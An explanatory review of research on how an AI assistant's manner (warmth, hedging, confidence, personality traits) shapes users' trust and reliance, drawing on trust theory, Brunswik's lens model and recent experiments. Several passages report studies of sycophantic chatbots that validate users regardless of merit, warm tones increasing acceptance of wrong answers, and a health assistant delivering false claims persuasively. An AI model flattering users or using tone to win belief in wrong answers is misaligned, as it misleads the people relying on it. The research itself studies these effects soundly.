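# Why Users Find One AI Assistant's Personality More Trustworthy Than Another's

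## Trust, reliance and informative cues

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. It runs on a large language model, a system that learns to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Assistants differ in accuracy and in manner. Some greet and encourage users, others keep to the point, and some qualify nearly every statement. An assistant's personality is its usual manner across answers: its tone, how much certainty it expresses, how readily it agrees, and how long its answers are. The term does not imply an inner life. Users can check only some of the answers they get, so they judge the rest partly by manner. Psychologists and computer scientists study how much manner sways users and whether users can learn anything about an answer from it.

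Suppose someone asks which South American country has the greatest plant biodiversity after Brazil. One assistant replies that this is an amazing question, that the answer is definitely Colombia, and that it would be happy to explore the topic further. Another replies, "Probably Colombia." Both are right. The first assistant's greeting is no evidence that its answer is correct. The second assistant's "probably" is a hedge, a word that lowers the stated certainty of an answer, and it may or may not be informative, depending on when that assistant uses such words. The question comes from an experiment by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*. A warm version of a chatbot rewrote the neutral version's answers, adding a greeting, emojis and a friendly close, so that two groups of people read the same facts in different tones.

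### Believing, following and liking

Trustworthiness is how much an assistant deserves trust because it is accurate, is honest and serves the user's interests. Perceived trustworthiness is how much a user believes the assistant deserves trust. Reliance is acting on the assistant's answer, and preference is choosing one assistant or response over another. In everyday speech, "trust" can mean any of these, and much of the confusion in the research comes from using the word just as loosely.

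An AI system's trustworthiness depends partly on who is relying on it. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time. It may deserve the trust of a novice, who does worse alone, but not that of an expert, who would want 95%. A system that classifies melanomas with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin deserves more trust from a light-skinned patient than from a dark-skinned one, even if both hold it to the same standard. In either case, people can misjudge how trustworthy the system is. Someone who trusts an assistant with a tax return because it answered three easy questions correctly is relying on very little evidence, and the paper cites evidence that lay people weigh a few personal experiences more heavily than large-scale tests.

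People may also act on advice they doubt. Someone with a tax form due at midnight may distrust an assistant's reading of a rule but enter its figure anyway, because there is nobody else to ask. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of gap in an experiment with 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat the participant's conduct as justified. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot less than participants who saw no banner, by 0.18 standard deviations on its morals and 0.11 on its performance. Yet afterwards they were about as convinced that they were in the right, and hardly more willing to apologise or make amends.

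The gap is less clear than the title suggests. Conviction fell by 0.08 standard deviations, which is close to 0.11. The margin of error extended to 0.19, beyond the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest, so the banner may have helped a little.

In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 participants read about an invented flood-barrier project, decided whether to approve the budget that experts recommended, and then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. In each condition, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget then rejected it. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about AI thought less of the assistant's competence but were more likely to follow it. Both associations were modest, and nobody tested what participants actually knew. Across the whole sample, people who trusted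 the assistant's competence more were still more likely to follow it, so trust matters to reliance but does not fully determine it.

Liking an assistant is also distinct from trusting or relying on it. A user may enjoy an assistant's company and still look up everything it says. In *The Decision to Verify*, where a browser extension recorded the sites that participants opened, 82 of 199 people consulted a website other than an AI tool on all six questions, and 63 never did so. People rated the warm chatbot as warmer, at 5.66 against 4.78 on a seven-point scale, but it had no detectable effect on whether they checked elsewhere. Preference also need not depend on accuracy. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on automation, describes findings that software using phrases like "You should definitely do this" appeals to dominant people and software using "Perhaps you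 should do this" appeals to submissive ones, though the advice could be identical.

Developers collect large amounts of preference data, which are records of which of two or more responses people chose as better. Search Arena, for instance, is a public platform that shows visitors answers from two models with web search and asks them to pick one. These records are used in training, so some users' preferences can shape the personality that others encounter. Persona tuning means training or instructing a model to speak with a chosen personality or tone. This can take little effort. The warm chatbot in *The Decision to Verify*, for example, got its manner largely from instructions such as "You are a warm, friendly assistant."

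### The grounds of trust

The most widely used account of what a sensible person would want to know before trusting someone comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor it. Vulnerability is the important part, because someone with nothing to lose can cooperate without trusting, and so can someone who knows that a third party will punish any deceit. Predictability is not enough for trust either. If a boss always punishes the bearer of bad news, employees can predict his reaction, so they don't bring him any.

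Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three judgements about the other party. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a good analyst may still be the wrong person to send to a client. Benevolence is wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable. The three can vary separately. For example, a mentor may be very knowledgeable and principled but not care about a junior colleague, who would then be unwise to confide a mistake. A mentor who does care can still badly damage the colleague's career by misreading office politics. Trust also depends on the truster, since some people start out more trusting than others.

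Of the three grounds for trust, ability is easy to apply to an assistant, which can be good at arithmetic and bad at case law. The other two are harder to apply. When software recommends a product, for example, it is unclear whose goodwill is in question. Lee and See translate the three grounds into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). On that reading, the benevolence in question is the developer's. But people judge one another largely on warmth and competence, roughly whether someone means well and whether they are capable. Users of a chatty assistant encounter a tone that resembles goodwill, and the assistant can have that tone whatever its developer's purposes are.

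Lee and See wrote about misplaced trust in automation such as autopilots and factory controllers. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Paper-mill operators made the opposite error by rejecting automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See therefore aim for appropriate reliance, in which people depend on automation as much as its capabilities warrant. More trust is an improvement only when people trusted the automation too little before. For a single answer from an AI assistant, overreliance means accepting the answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

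Two of Lee and See's distinctions are important for assistants. The first is between the overall level of trust and its resolution, meaning how precisely a user's trust reflects differences in performance. A user who trusts every assistant at about 80% may have the right average and still be unable to tell a system that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time. The second is specificity, or whether trust attaches to the whole system or to one function of it at one moment. Users need the specific kind when an assistant is excellent in general but wrong about a particular date. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between trust and capability. In work on language models, it usually means something narrower, the match between the confidence an assistant states and the share of its answers that are right at that confidence.

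### Measuring trust

The simplest way to find out whether people trust an assistant is to ask them. The questionnaire in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) measures performance trust with words such as "reliable", "consistent", "capable" and "skilled", and moral trust with words such as "sincere", "candid", "principled" and "ethical". Its designers cut an initial 62 items to 16, in four groups of four, according to *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), an entry in the Human-Robot Interaction (HRI) Scale Database. People probably don't hold four separate kinds of trust, however. *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) reports that when 798 people responded to scenarios in which a robot's behaviour changed for better or worse, their answers best fitted two kinds, one combining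 reliable with capable and the other combining ethical with sincere.

In the flood-barrier experiment, Yazan and colleagues measured trust in the assistant's competence separately from emotional trust, which is closer to feeling comfortable about depending on it. With the other kind of trust held constant, people who rated the assistant's competence higher lost more confidence in the experts it was arguing against, while people with more emotional trust lost less. These opposite associations were almost equal in size, so a single trust score would have shown almost no association with lost confidence in the experts.

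A trust questionnaire records what users believe, so a high score is good only if the assistant is good. It also sums up a whole conversation, so it doesn't show whether users trusted the right answers and doubted the wrong ones. Some researchers therefore observe what people do. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) combined a trust scale with a test of whether participants kept using their assigned assistant, and followed its recommendations, once they were no longer required to use it. But people also keep using things out of habit or to save effort, so continued use doesn't necessarily show trust. The flood-barrier experiment counted how many people switched their decision to match the assistant's argument. This measures reliance but not overreliance, because the scenario was invented and neither the experts nor the assistant had a right answer to give.

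An experiment has to control whether the assistant is right to separate good judgement from blind faith. If the assistant is always right, careful and credulous users behave the same way. In *The Decision to Verify*, each participant answered six multiple-choice questions after seeing a chatbot's answers, three of which, chosen at random, were wrong and the rest right. Agreeing with a wrong answer counts as overreliance, and disagreeing with a right one counts as underreliance. Comparing the two shows whether a trait or tone makes people more discerning or just more likely to agree.

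Each additional standard deviation of general trust in chatbots multiplied a participant's odds of answering correctly by about 1.7 when the chatbot was right and by about 0.7 when it was wrong. Across all questions, the two effects cancelled out, and trust did not predict accuracy. Suspicion was little better at separating the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot did worse on it when the chatbot was right and better when it was wrong. In Lee and See's terms, the participants' trust had poor resolution, meaning that it did not closely track whether the chatbot was right.

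The assistant in the experiment was wrong half the time, which is more often than the ones people use. Yazan and colleagues had trouble finding questions it would get wrong. They had planned to reuse questions that earlier models had failed, but newer models could answer most of them, so they wrote five of the six questions themselves. With an assistant that is nearly always right, a trusting user would do better on average but would be just as vulnerable when it did make an error. The experiment also measured trust after the task, so participants who noticed a mistake by the chatbot may have reported less trust as a result.

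### Cues and the lens model

Users cannot observe accuracy or honesty directly, so they infer them from cues, which are features of a response such as a hedge, a compliment or its length. The psychologist Egon Brunswik modelled this kind of inference in the mid-twentieth century, building on an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) sets out the model's modern form. The cues sit like a lens between the thing a person wants to know and the person's judgement of it, and each cue is linked to both. A cue's validity is its correlation with the truth, and its use is its correlation with the judgement. Achievement, the model's term for how well the person does overall, is the correlation between judgement and truth over many cases.

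Kenneth Hammond applied the model to ten clinical psychologists in 1955. Each estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to inkblots. The median correlation between the clinicians' estimates and the results of a standard IQ test was 0.47. Hammond could also correlate each inkblot feature with the test scores and with the estimates, which could help show whether errors came from a feature that predicted little or from a clinician who gave a feature the wrong weight.

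For an assistant, the truth might be whether an answer is correct, the cue whether the answer contains a hedge, and the judgement how far the user trusts it. If the hedge is the only thing connecting the user's trust with the facts, achievement is simply validity multiplied by use. A cue with a validity of 0.5 and a use of 0.8 yields 0.4. A cue with no validity yields zero, however heavily the user leans on it, and so does a valid cue that the user ignores. For several cues there is a general formula, the lens model equation, which Tucker published in 1964:

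r = G × R₁ × R₂ + C × √(1 − R₁²) × √(1 − R₂²)

Here r is achievement. R₁ is how well all the cues together predict the truth, and R₂ is how closely the user's judgements follow the cues. G is the correlation between the cues' predictions of the truth and their predictions of the user's judgements, so it is high when the user gives each cue the weight it deserves. The second half of the formula, which contains C, covers whatever the user gets right that a weighted sum of the cues leaves out. Trust is well placed when the user's use of each cue matches its validity. If an assistant's hedges are informative and its warmth is constant, a user who pays close attention to warmth and ignores hedges has a low G and gains little from the available cues.

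A cue's validity has to be worked out separately for each thing a user might want to know, because a cue could predict accuracy without predicting honesty. Its validity is also specific to one assistant and one kind of task, and retraining the model can change it without any visible sign.

Schlicker and colleagues, who brought the lens model to AI systems, add that a cue must be available and the user must notice it. The quality of the data behind a model would be very informative, but users rarely have access to it, and they are likely to miss a fact behind an obscure link. They are often left with surface cues. Schlicker and colleagues give human-likeness as an example of a cue that users rely on heavily but that may have no validity, since designers can make any system human-like regardless of what it can do.

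Much the same is true of most of an assistant's personality. Among people, certain cues stay valid because they are hard to fake. A surgeon's qualification, for example, takes years to earn and would be even harder to earn without learning surgery. A language model can say "I am certain" as easily when it is wrong as when it is right, and the same holds for a compliment or an apology. Economists call such messages cheap talk. A human adviser who is confidently wrong may at least lose a client, whereas an assistant has no reputation of its own to lose, and one bad answer does its developer very little harm. Liao and Sundar, in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022), warn that designers can manipulate the cues people base their trust on without changing the underlying system, and that well-meaning designers may also choose misleading cues.

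Statements of confidence can be informative even when they take no effort to make. A weather forecaster can easily say "70 per cent", but the number stays meaningful because anyone can compare a year of such forecasts with a year of rain. An assistant's wording could be informative in a similar way if its training ties that wording to its chances of being right, though the listener cannot tell from the wording whether this has happened.

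### Two assistants that hedge equally often

Two hypothetical assistants answer the same 100 questions. Each gets 80 right and 20 wrong, and each hedges on 30 answers. The selective assistant hedges on 15 wrong answers and 15 correct ones. The random assistant hedges on 6 wrong answers and 24 correct ones, as expected by chance when a fifth of all answers are wrong.

| | Selective assistant | Random assistant |
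|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Hedged answers | 30 | 30 |
| Errors among the hedged answers | 15 of 30 (50%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Correct among the unhedged answers | 65 of 70 (93%) | 56 of 70 (80%) |
| Correlation between hedging and error | 0.49 | 0 |

The two assistants sound equally modest, and users would probably rate their tone alike on a questionnaire, but the selective assistant's hedges are much more useful. Suppose a user looks up every hedged answer, always finds the truth, and accepts the rest. With the selective assistant, those 30 checks catch 15 errors, and the user ends up with 95 correct answers. The same number of checks catches only 6 errors with the random assistant and leaves the user with 86 correct answers, which is no better than checking 30 answers at random.

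The benefit depends on what the user does with the hedges. Someone who ignores them gets 80 right answers from either assistant. Someone who rejects every hedged answer from the selective assistant avoids 15 errors but also rejects 15 correct answers, which is underreliance. Someone who accepts every unhedged answer still accepts 5 errors from the selective assistant and 14 from the random one.

A user cannot tell from a single reply which assistant they are using. A user who checked ten hedged answers from each would expect to find about five errors from the selective assistant and two from the random one, but chance could easily hide that difference. Telling the assistants apart requires a record of many answers marked right or wrong, which few users keep.

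## How people form an impression of a chatbot's character

Users usually form an impression of an assistant's character from a single reply, though one reply reveals little about how reliable it is. This happened even with the earliest chatbots. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2025) describe ELIZA, a 1966 program that played a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. It matched patterns and swapped words without understanding what anyone typed. The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, knew this, yet she asked for privacy to continue her conversation with it.

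### Reading character into text

A person's wording gives some information about their character. Psychologists usually describe personality with five traits, the Big Five: openness (curiosity and creativity), conscientiousness (diligence and order), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety), whose opposite is emotional stability. Researchers have linked these traits to features of the language people use in essays, stories and text messages. Readers learn such associations over their lives and still apply them when the writer is a program.

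Small changes in wording are enough to change people's impression of a chatbot's character. Rahman and Desai describe an experiment in which researchers wrote extraverted and introverted versions of a chatbot. Both gave the same information, but they differed in the length of their replies, their use of emojis and exclamation marks, and how much they disclosed about themselves. Users can reliably tell such extremes apart, although it is hard to make a chatbot seem convincingly introverted through text alone.

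Sophie Körner and colleagues asked seven language models and 70 people to describe themselves in German, then had ten other people rate the writers' personalities. According to Mainz University's press release about the study, *Chatbots with personality?* (2026), the raters scored the models higher than the humans on every trait, especially emotional stability. They could also tell with 83% accuracy whether a person or a model had written a text, so they can't have mistaken most of the models for people. But the researchers had asked for these ratings. Testing whether people treat a machine as a character unprompted requires observing something they do without being asked.

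### Social rules applied to computers

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues ran many experiments in which they took a finding about how people treat one another, replaced one of the people with a computer, and checked whether the finding still held. One such finding is that people speak more favourably of an interviewer when he asks about himself than when someone else asks about him. In an experiment published in 1994, a desktop computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them on 12 questions and then praised its own teaching. Students who rated its performance on the same computer gave it an average of 5.6, while those who used an identical computer in the next room gave it 4.5. The students appeared to be sparing the machine's feelings, even though it had no face or voice and never referred to itself as "I".

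Reeves and Nass, in *The Media Equation*, collected evidence that people respond socially to computers and other media. People treated computers with female voices differently from computers with male voices, and responded to a large face on a screen as though it had come too close. Reeves and Nass explained this by evolution. For most of human history only living things, and mostly other humans, behaved socially, so the brain developed quick responses to social behaviour and has had no time to develop different ones for machines. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, described the responses as mindless, meaning that people apply a familiar social rule without considering whether it fits. They denied that this was anthropomorphism, the belief that a thing has human qualities, since someone can be polite to a computer while being sure that it has no feelings. They also reported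 effects that did not involve conversation, such as people thinking that a "specialist" television set showed better content than a "generalist" one.

According to the account known as "Computers Are Social Actors", people respond to computers socially. If these responses are automatic, users can't protect themselves from a friendly tone by remembering that it comes from a program, but if the responses are learned, they may weaken as people gain experience with chatbots.

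Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment as closely as possible with 132 people at a Dutch university. The average rating was 5.7 whether people answered on the same computer or the other one. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to new technology. In the early 1990s even daily computer users had rarely seen a computer behave socially, and other failures to find the effect also involved technology that was no longer novel. But the original experiment had only ten people in each group, so chance may have exaggerated its result. Heyselaar also suggests that people today may assume all computers are connected, so they might have been polite on both machines. Both new averages are close to the original "polite" score and well above the original "frank" one, which fits this explanation well, though ratings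 from different countries and decades are hard to compare.

Other experiments compare machines directly with people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found that people made more social displays towards an interviewer when they believed it was human than when they believed it was a computer. In *One size fits all?* (2026), people behaved less considerately towards robots than towards humans, even after the researchers adapted the task for robots. Social responses to machines are therefore weaker than responses to people, and they depend partly on whether users believe they are dealing with a machine.

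Some researchers now think that people develop separate habits for dealing with media, which gradually replace the ones they learned from other people. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026), which summarises this dispute, still predicts the original effect with chatbots, because they are fairly new and give richer social signals than 1990s desktop computers. The strong claim that everyone responds automatically, whatever their experience, seems doubtful. But experiments that randomly varied a chatbot's social manner support the weaker claim that this manner affects how people judge it.

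### Do people trust an assistant that resembles them?

Nass's group also tested whether people prefer computers with personalities like their own, a tendency called similarity attraction among humans. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) studied how 48 people responded to computers with either a dominant or a submissive manner. A minimal set of cues was enough to create the two personalities, and people responded to them much as they would to similar human personalities, preferring the one that resembled their own. Lee and See describe an effect of this kind, in which "definitely" appeals to dominant people and "perhaps" to submissive people.

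Later results are mixed on similarity attraction, which would explain why users disagree about assistants. Rahman and Desai review experiments in which extraverts preferred an extraverted voice and customers engaged more with a service chatbot that was about as extraverted as they were. They also cite a later experiment by Isbister and Nass in which people tended to prefer a character whose personality complemented theirs. Another team matched a health assistant to its users on all five personality traits and found no significant benefit.

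In their own experiment, Rahman and Desai asked 150 American adults to plan a day trip to New York with an assistant that was low, medium or high on all five traits, with emotional stability in place of neuroticism. Average trust was 5.30 for the low version, 5.79 for the medium one and 5.52 for the high one. Only the difference between low and medium was statistically significant. An assistant that is low on every trait is careless and anxious as well as reserved, so people had reason to distrust it whatever their own personalities.

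Participants who were more similar to their assistant trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.29. But the medium version was also the closest to most participants' own personalities, so the correlation partly reflects how well that version did in general. After Rahman and Desai accounted for which version each person had used, similarity explained only another 2.5% of the variation in trust, a result at the edge of statistical significance. Similarity may matter a little, but knowing a user's personality would not help much to predict which assistant that user will trust.

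### Warmth and competence

A different approach starts from the two things people most want to know about a stranger. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick argue in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* that social animals must immediately judge whether another animal means them good or ill (warmth), and then whether it can act on its intentions (competence). These judgements correspond roughly to benevolence and ability in Mayer and colleagues' account of trust. An able enemy is more dangerous than a clumsy one, so it makes sense to judge warmth first.

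It is less obvious that warmth should come first with a chatbot, which most people consult for information. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied warmth and competence separately. Their 115 participants came from the University of Southern California and the surrounding area and had an average age of 20.7. Each discussed biology, American history, healthy living or relationships with a chatbot that ran on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and of competence, in all nine combinations. For the other 57, they varied cognitive empathy (understanding someone's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing their feelings) in the same way. Every participant interacted with each combination twice and rated the chatbot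 on seven-point scales after each pair of interactions. This made 18 interactions per person and more than 2,000 in all.

The table gives the average change in ratings when a quality went from minimal to maximal.

| Quality raised from minimal to maximal | Change in trust | Change in human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 | No clear change |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.37 |
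| Affective empathy | No clear change | +0.49 |

Competence had by far the largest effect on trust. A friendlier chatbot seemed much more like a person but only slightly more trustworthy. The chi-squared statistic, which is larger when the evidence for an effect is stronger, was 290 for competence and 20 for warmth in the case of trust. For human-likeness, it was 92 for warmth and about 3 for competence, a value that chance could easily produce.

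Raising warmth from minimal to medium increased trust by 0.54 points, while raising it from medium to maximal added about 0.06, too little to distinguish from zero. People noticed the second increase, rating the maximal version more than a point warmer than the medium one, but they didn't trust it more. The first increase in competence also had most of the effect, but the second still added about a third of a point.

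Participants' ratings show that the two manipulations were about equally noticeable. The competence instructions moved perceived competence by 2.97 points, and the warmth instructions moved perceived warmth by 2.83. A stronger manipulation therefore seems unlikely to explain why competence mattered more.

A bigger problem is that the competence instructions may have made some answers worse as well as less confident. They defined competence by traits such as intelligence, skill and confidence, so a model told to express low competence may have given vague or wrong answers. Participants rated the most competent version about three points more useful than the least competent one, which is a very large gap for a change of tone alone. If the answers were worse, people were right to trust them less, and the experiment shows that users respond to the quality of answers. It cannot show how much a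 chatbot could raise trust by sounding competent while giving the same answers. The warmth instructions had a similar but smaller flaw, because they listed trustworthiness and sincerity among the traits of a warm speaker.

The results for empathy may also partly reflect competence. Making the chatbot show more cognitive empathy raised participants' ratings of its competence by 0.80 points but their ratings of its cognitive empathy by only 0.31. Perhaps a chatbot that addresses what the user is really asking gives a better answer, so users see it as more competent. Appearing to share the user's feelings made the chatbot seem more human but had no detectable effect on trust.

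Trust did not differ clearly between factual and personal topics, but ratings of the chatbot's human-likeness did. In the warmth and competence group, people who discussed health or relationships rated it 4.09, against 3.32 for those who discussed biology or history. The trust measure was a single question about how much the participant trusted the AI, so it could not separate trust in the chatbot's facts from trust in its intentions. Warmth might matter more for trust in its intentions. The students also saw nine versions in quick succession, which makes differences more noticeable than they would be to someone who uses one assistant every day.

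### Seeming less like a machine

If a friendly manner makes a chatbot seem more human, it may also change which of its limitations users have in mind. Many people assume that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions, a rule of thumb researchers call the negative machine heuristic. In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Maggie Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational style weakens this belief. (She is not the Liao who wrote with Sundar about responsible design in 2022.) They fixed their plan in advance and randomly gave 477 people either a more conversational assistant or a less conversational one.

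*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State University news article, describes a study in which participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared set, and it replied with false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants who got the more conversational assistant were more likely to find the information credible, even when it was as plainly wrong as the ginger claim.

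In Liao and Sundar's analysis, the conversational style raised trust by weakening the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are bad at emotion and subjective judgement. This is odd, because neither ability has any bearing on whether ginger cures cancer. Participants who saw less of this weakness in the chatbot seem to have taken that as a reason to worry less about its accuracy. The style probably did weaken the belief, because the researchers assigned styles at random. The evidence that the weaker belief then raised trust is less strong, because they only measured the belief, and something else could have made the same people more trusting.

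The experiment also tested ways of encouraging people to check the answers. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had to click a verification button before going on, others could choose whether to click one, and the rest had no such feature. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked, but they may have been more doubtful to begin with, so checking may not explain all of their lower trust. Because every answer was false, the lower trust among people who clicked could reflect either better judgement or just more suspicion.

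Each participant in this experiment judged a single exchange, whereas Klein and Utz (2026), in *Tool or Social Actor?*, surveyed existing users of conversational AI in four waves, starting with 618 people and ending with 485. They asked whether people saw the AI as a tool or as a social actor and how credible they found it. Within each wave, how people saw the AI was linked to how much they enjoyed it and how intelligent they thought it was, and through these to how credible they found it. In the first wave, how people saw the AI was also linked to credibility through social presence, the sense of being with somebody. Whether people mainly typed or spoke to the AI had no such indirect effect on credibility.

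These links disappeared when Klein and Utz looked at changes over time, using a statistical model that separates lasting differences between people from changes within one person. Suppose that Anna always enjoys her assistant and believes it, while Ben does neither. Comparing them suggests that enjoyment goes with belief, but it doesn't show that Ben would believe his assistant more next month if he began to enjoy it today. Klein and Utz found no support for that kind of influence over time. The links within each wave may therefore come mostly from lasting differences between people, such as a generally positive attitude to technology.

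The two studies are compatible. A conversational style can make a false answer more credible in the moment without making the reader more trusting over months. A survey with long gaps between waves could also miss an effect that fades within minutes or hours.

### Why users disagree about the same assistant

Most of these results are averages, and two people can form opposite opinions of the same assistant. One reason may be that an assistant's manner combines several traits, some of which raise trust while others lower it. Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, had GPT-4 rewrite three answers to sound high or low on each of the Big Five traits while keeping the facts. The answers covered landmarks in Iceland, a spaghetti recipe and the plot of a film. Each of 190 people read screenshots that varied in one trait and rated the information's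 credibility on seven-point scales.

| Trait | Credibility when high | Credibility when low |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 5.57 | 3.85 |
| Agreeableness | 4.83 | 3.81 |
| Extraversion | 4.71 | 5.34 |
| Neuroticism | 4.58 | 5.20 |
| Openness | 4.87 | 5.06 (no clear difference) |

People usually think of both agreeableness and extraversion as part of a friendly manner, but agreeableness raised credibility and extraversion lowered it. A cheerful assistant is often high on both, so how believable a user finds it could well depend on whether they mainly notice its kindness or its exuberance. Trusting an assistant is also different from liking it. Although extraversion lowered credibility, people in an earlier experiment that Byeon and colleagues cite came to prefer an extraverted health chatbot after repeated use.

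Conscientiousness had a large effect partly because the conscientious answers contained more information. They averaged 208 words, compared with 141 for the careless ones. The conscientious recipe gave exact measurements and timings, while the careless one told readers to chop up a few cloves of garlic. Completeness was one of the five things that participants rated to produce the credibility score, so the fuller answers deserved a higher score. The effect of the neurotic answers was more clearly due to tone. They added worries to each step of the recipe and ended sentences with "okay?" or "right?", which may have made the chatbot seem unsure of facts that had not changed.

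Users can also read the same behaviour in opposite ways. Garg, M and DeLaPena (2026), in *Personality-Driven AI Agents*, gave 14 software developers three versions of a coding agent, which edits code on a user's behalf. All three ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. A cautious version checked its work at length and warned of risks, a bold version offered several options and went ahead confidently, and the third had no added personality. Average trust did not differ clearly between them, but seven developers preferred the bold agent and three the cautious one. Four saw the bold agent's confidence as recklessness and lost trust in it, while three found the cautious agent's thoroughness excessive. Trust ratings for the bold agent were much more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.28 against 0.73.

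These proportions are very rough because they come from only 14 people. The developers disagreed even though the code passed its tests in all 42 sessions. As far as the tests could show, the bold agent was not reckless, and the cautious agent's warnings did not indicate worse code. In the lens model's terms, the developers differed in how they used a cue that had no validity for this outcome. Some may have had other outcomes in mind, however. Code that passes its tests can still be hard to maintain, and a developer who has seen a confident colleague break a live system has a reason to value extra checks even when their benefit doesn't appear in test results.

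People also want different things from an assistant, depending on the task. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people adjusted a chatbot's personality with eight sliders, which included decency, vibrancy, engagement and "serviceability", or helpfulness. Each person talked to it about a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a difficult team project. Nearly everyone wanted it to be helpful, but the other settings varied. For the deadline, 47% of participants ended with a lively, engaged and knowledgeable partner, and 38% with a plain assistant that was high on helpfulness and low on most other traits. An assistant with one fixed personality would have disappointed many of them. What a person wanted could also change during a conversation. When discussing the nightmare, 63% moved settings up and down, though the study encouraged this by inviting them to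 change one slider after every reply.

Participants' trust in the chatbot after using it averaged 3.85 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.57 for their trust in automation in general before. This is weak evidence that control over personality increases trust, because the two questionnaires asked about different things and nobody used a version of the chatbot without sliders. People might have rated any pleasant chatbot above automation in general.

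In their comments, participants disagreed even about what a friendly assistant sounds like. Many liked the chatbot's respectful, professional tone, but two wanted it to be rougher and blunter because they thought a friend would talk that way.

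## Warmth

Developers and researchers make an assistant seem warm with greetings, praise, expressions of sympathy, informal wording and emojis. None of these requires the assistant to agree with the user, because warmth is about how it treats the person, not whether it accepts their claims. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) gives the example of someone who writes that they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. An assistant can say it is sorry they are feeling low and then explain that the Earth is a sphere. It can also agree, without any warmth, that the Earth is flat.

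Warmth is easily confused with agreement. Praising a user's theory comes close to endorsing it, though praising a question does not, and "that makes sense" can refer to a feeling or to a belief. Researchers also create warmth in different ways, so a result for one kind may not hold for another. The warm chatbots of Yazan and colleagues used greetings, praise and emojis. Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out emojis and most greetings. Their instructions, which *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reprints, specified the voice of "someone's closest and most supportive friend", with reassurance, encouragement and validation of the user's feelings.

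### Agreeing with a friendly chatbot

In a six-question experiment, Yazan and colleagues directly tested whether a warm tone makes people accept wrong answers. The 199 participants had help from a GPT-4.1 chatbot that was wrong half the time. They could also open a web search with a button next to the chatbot, or use any other source.

When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than the neutral one. Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing (0.72 on the log-odds scale, p = 0.030), so someone with a 35% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 53% chance of accepting it from the warm one. That would be a large effect for adding "Amazing question!" and a few emojis, but the estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.9 times the odds, so the true effect could be close to zero.

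Participants' accuracy on the same questions did not clearly fall (p = 0.347). Agreement with the chatbot can rise without accuracy falling, because three of the four options on each question were wrong and a participant could switch from one wrong option to the chatbot's wrong option.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth matters mainly when the chatbot is wrong. They suggest that a wrong answer tends to conflict with what people find elsewhere, and that a friendly tone then makes an uncertain person more likely to side with the chatbot. But warmth had almost the same estimated effect when the chatbot was right (0.66, just missing statistical significance at p = 0.057), so the two estimates give no reason to think that warmth works differently on right and wrong answers. For all answers together, the effect was 0.47 (p = 0.077). A simpler reading is that warmth may make people a little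 more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, which would help them when it is right and harm them when it is wrong, as general trust in chatbots did in the same experiment.

The researchers also describe the influence as subconscious. When they asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its manner. Four said its cheerfulness made them trust it less, and three said it made them trust it more. The other 192 not mentioning its manner is weak evidence that they didn't notice it, since people often leave out things they noticed.

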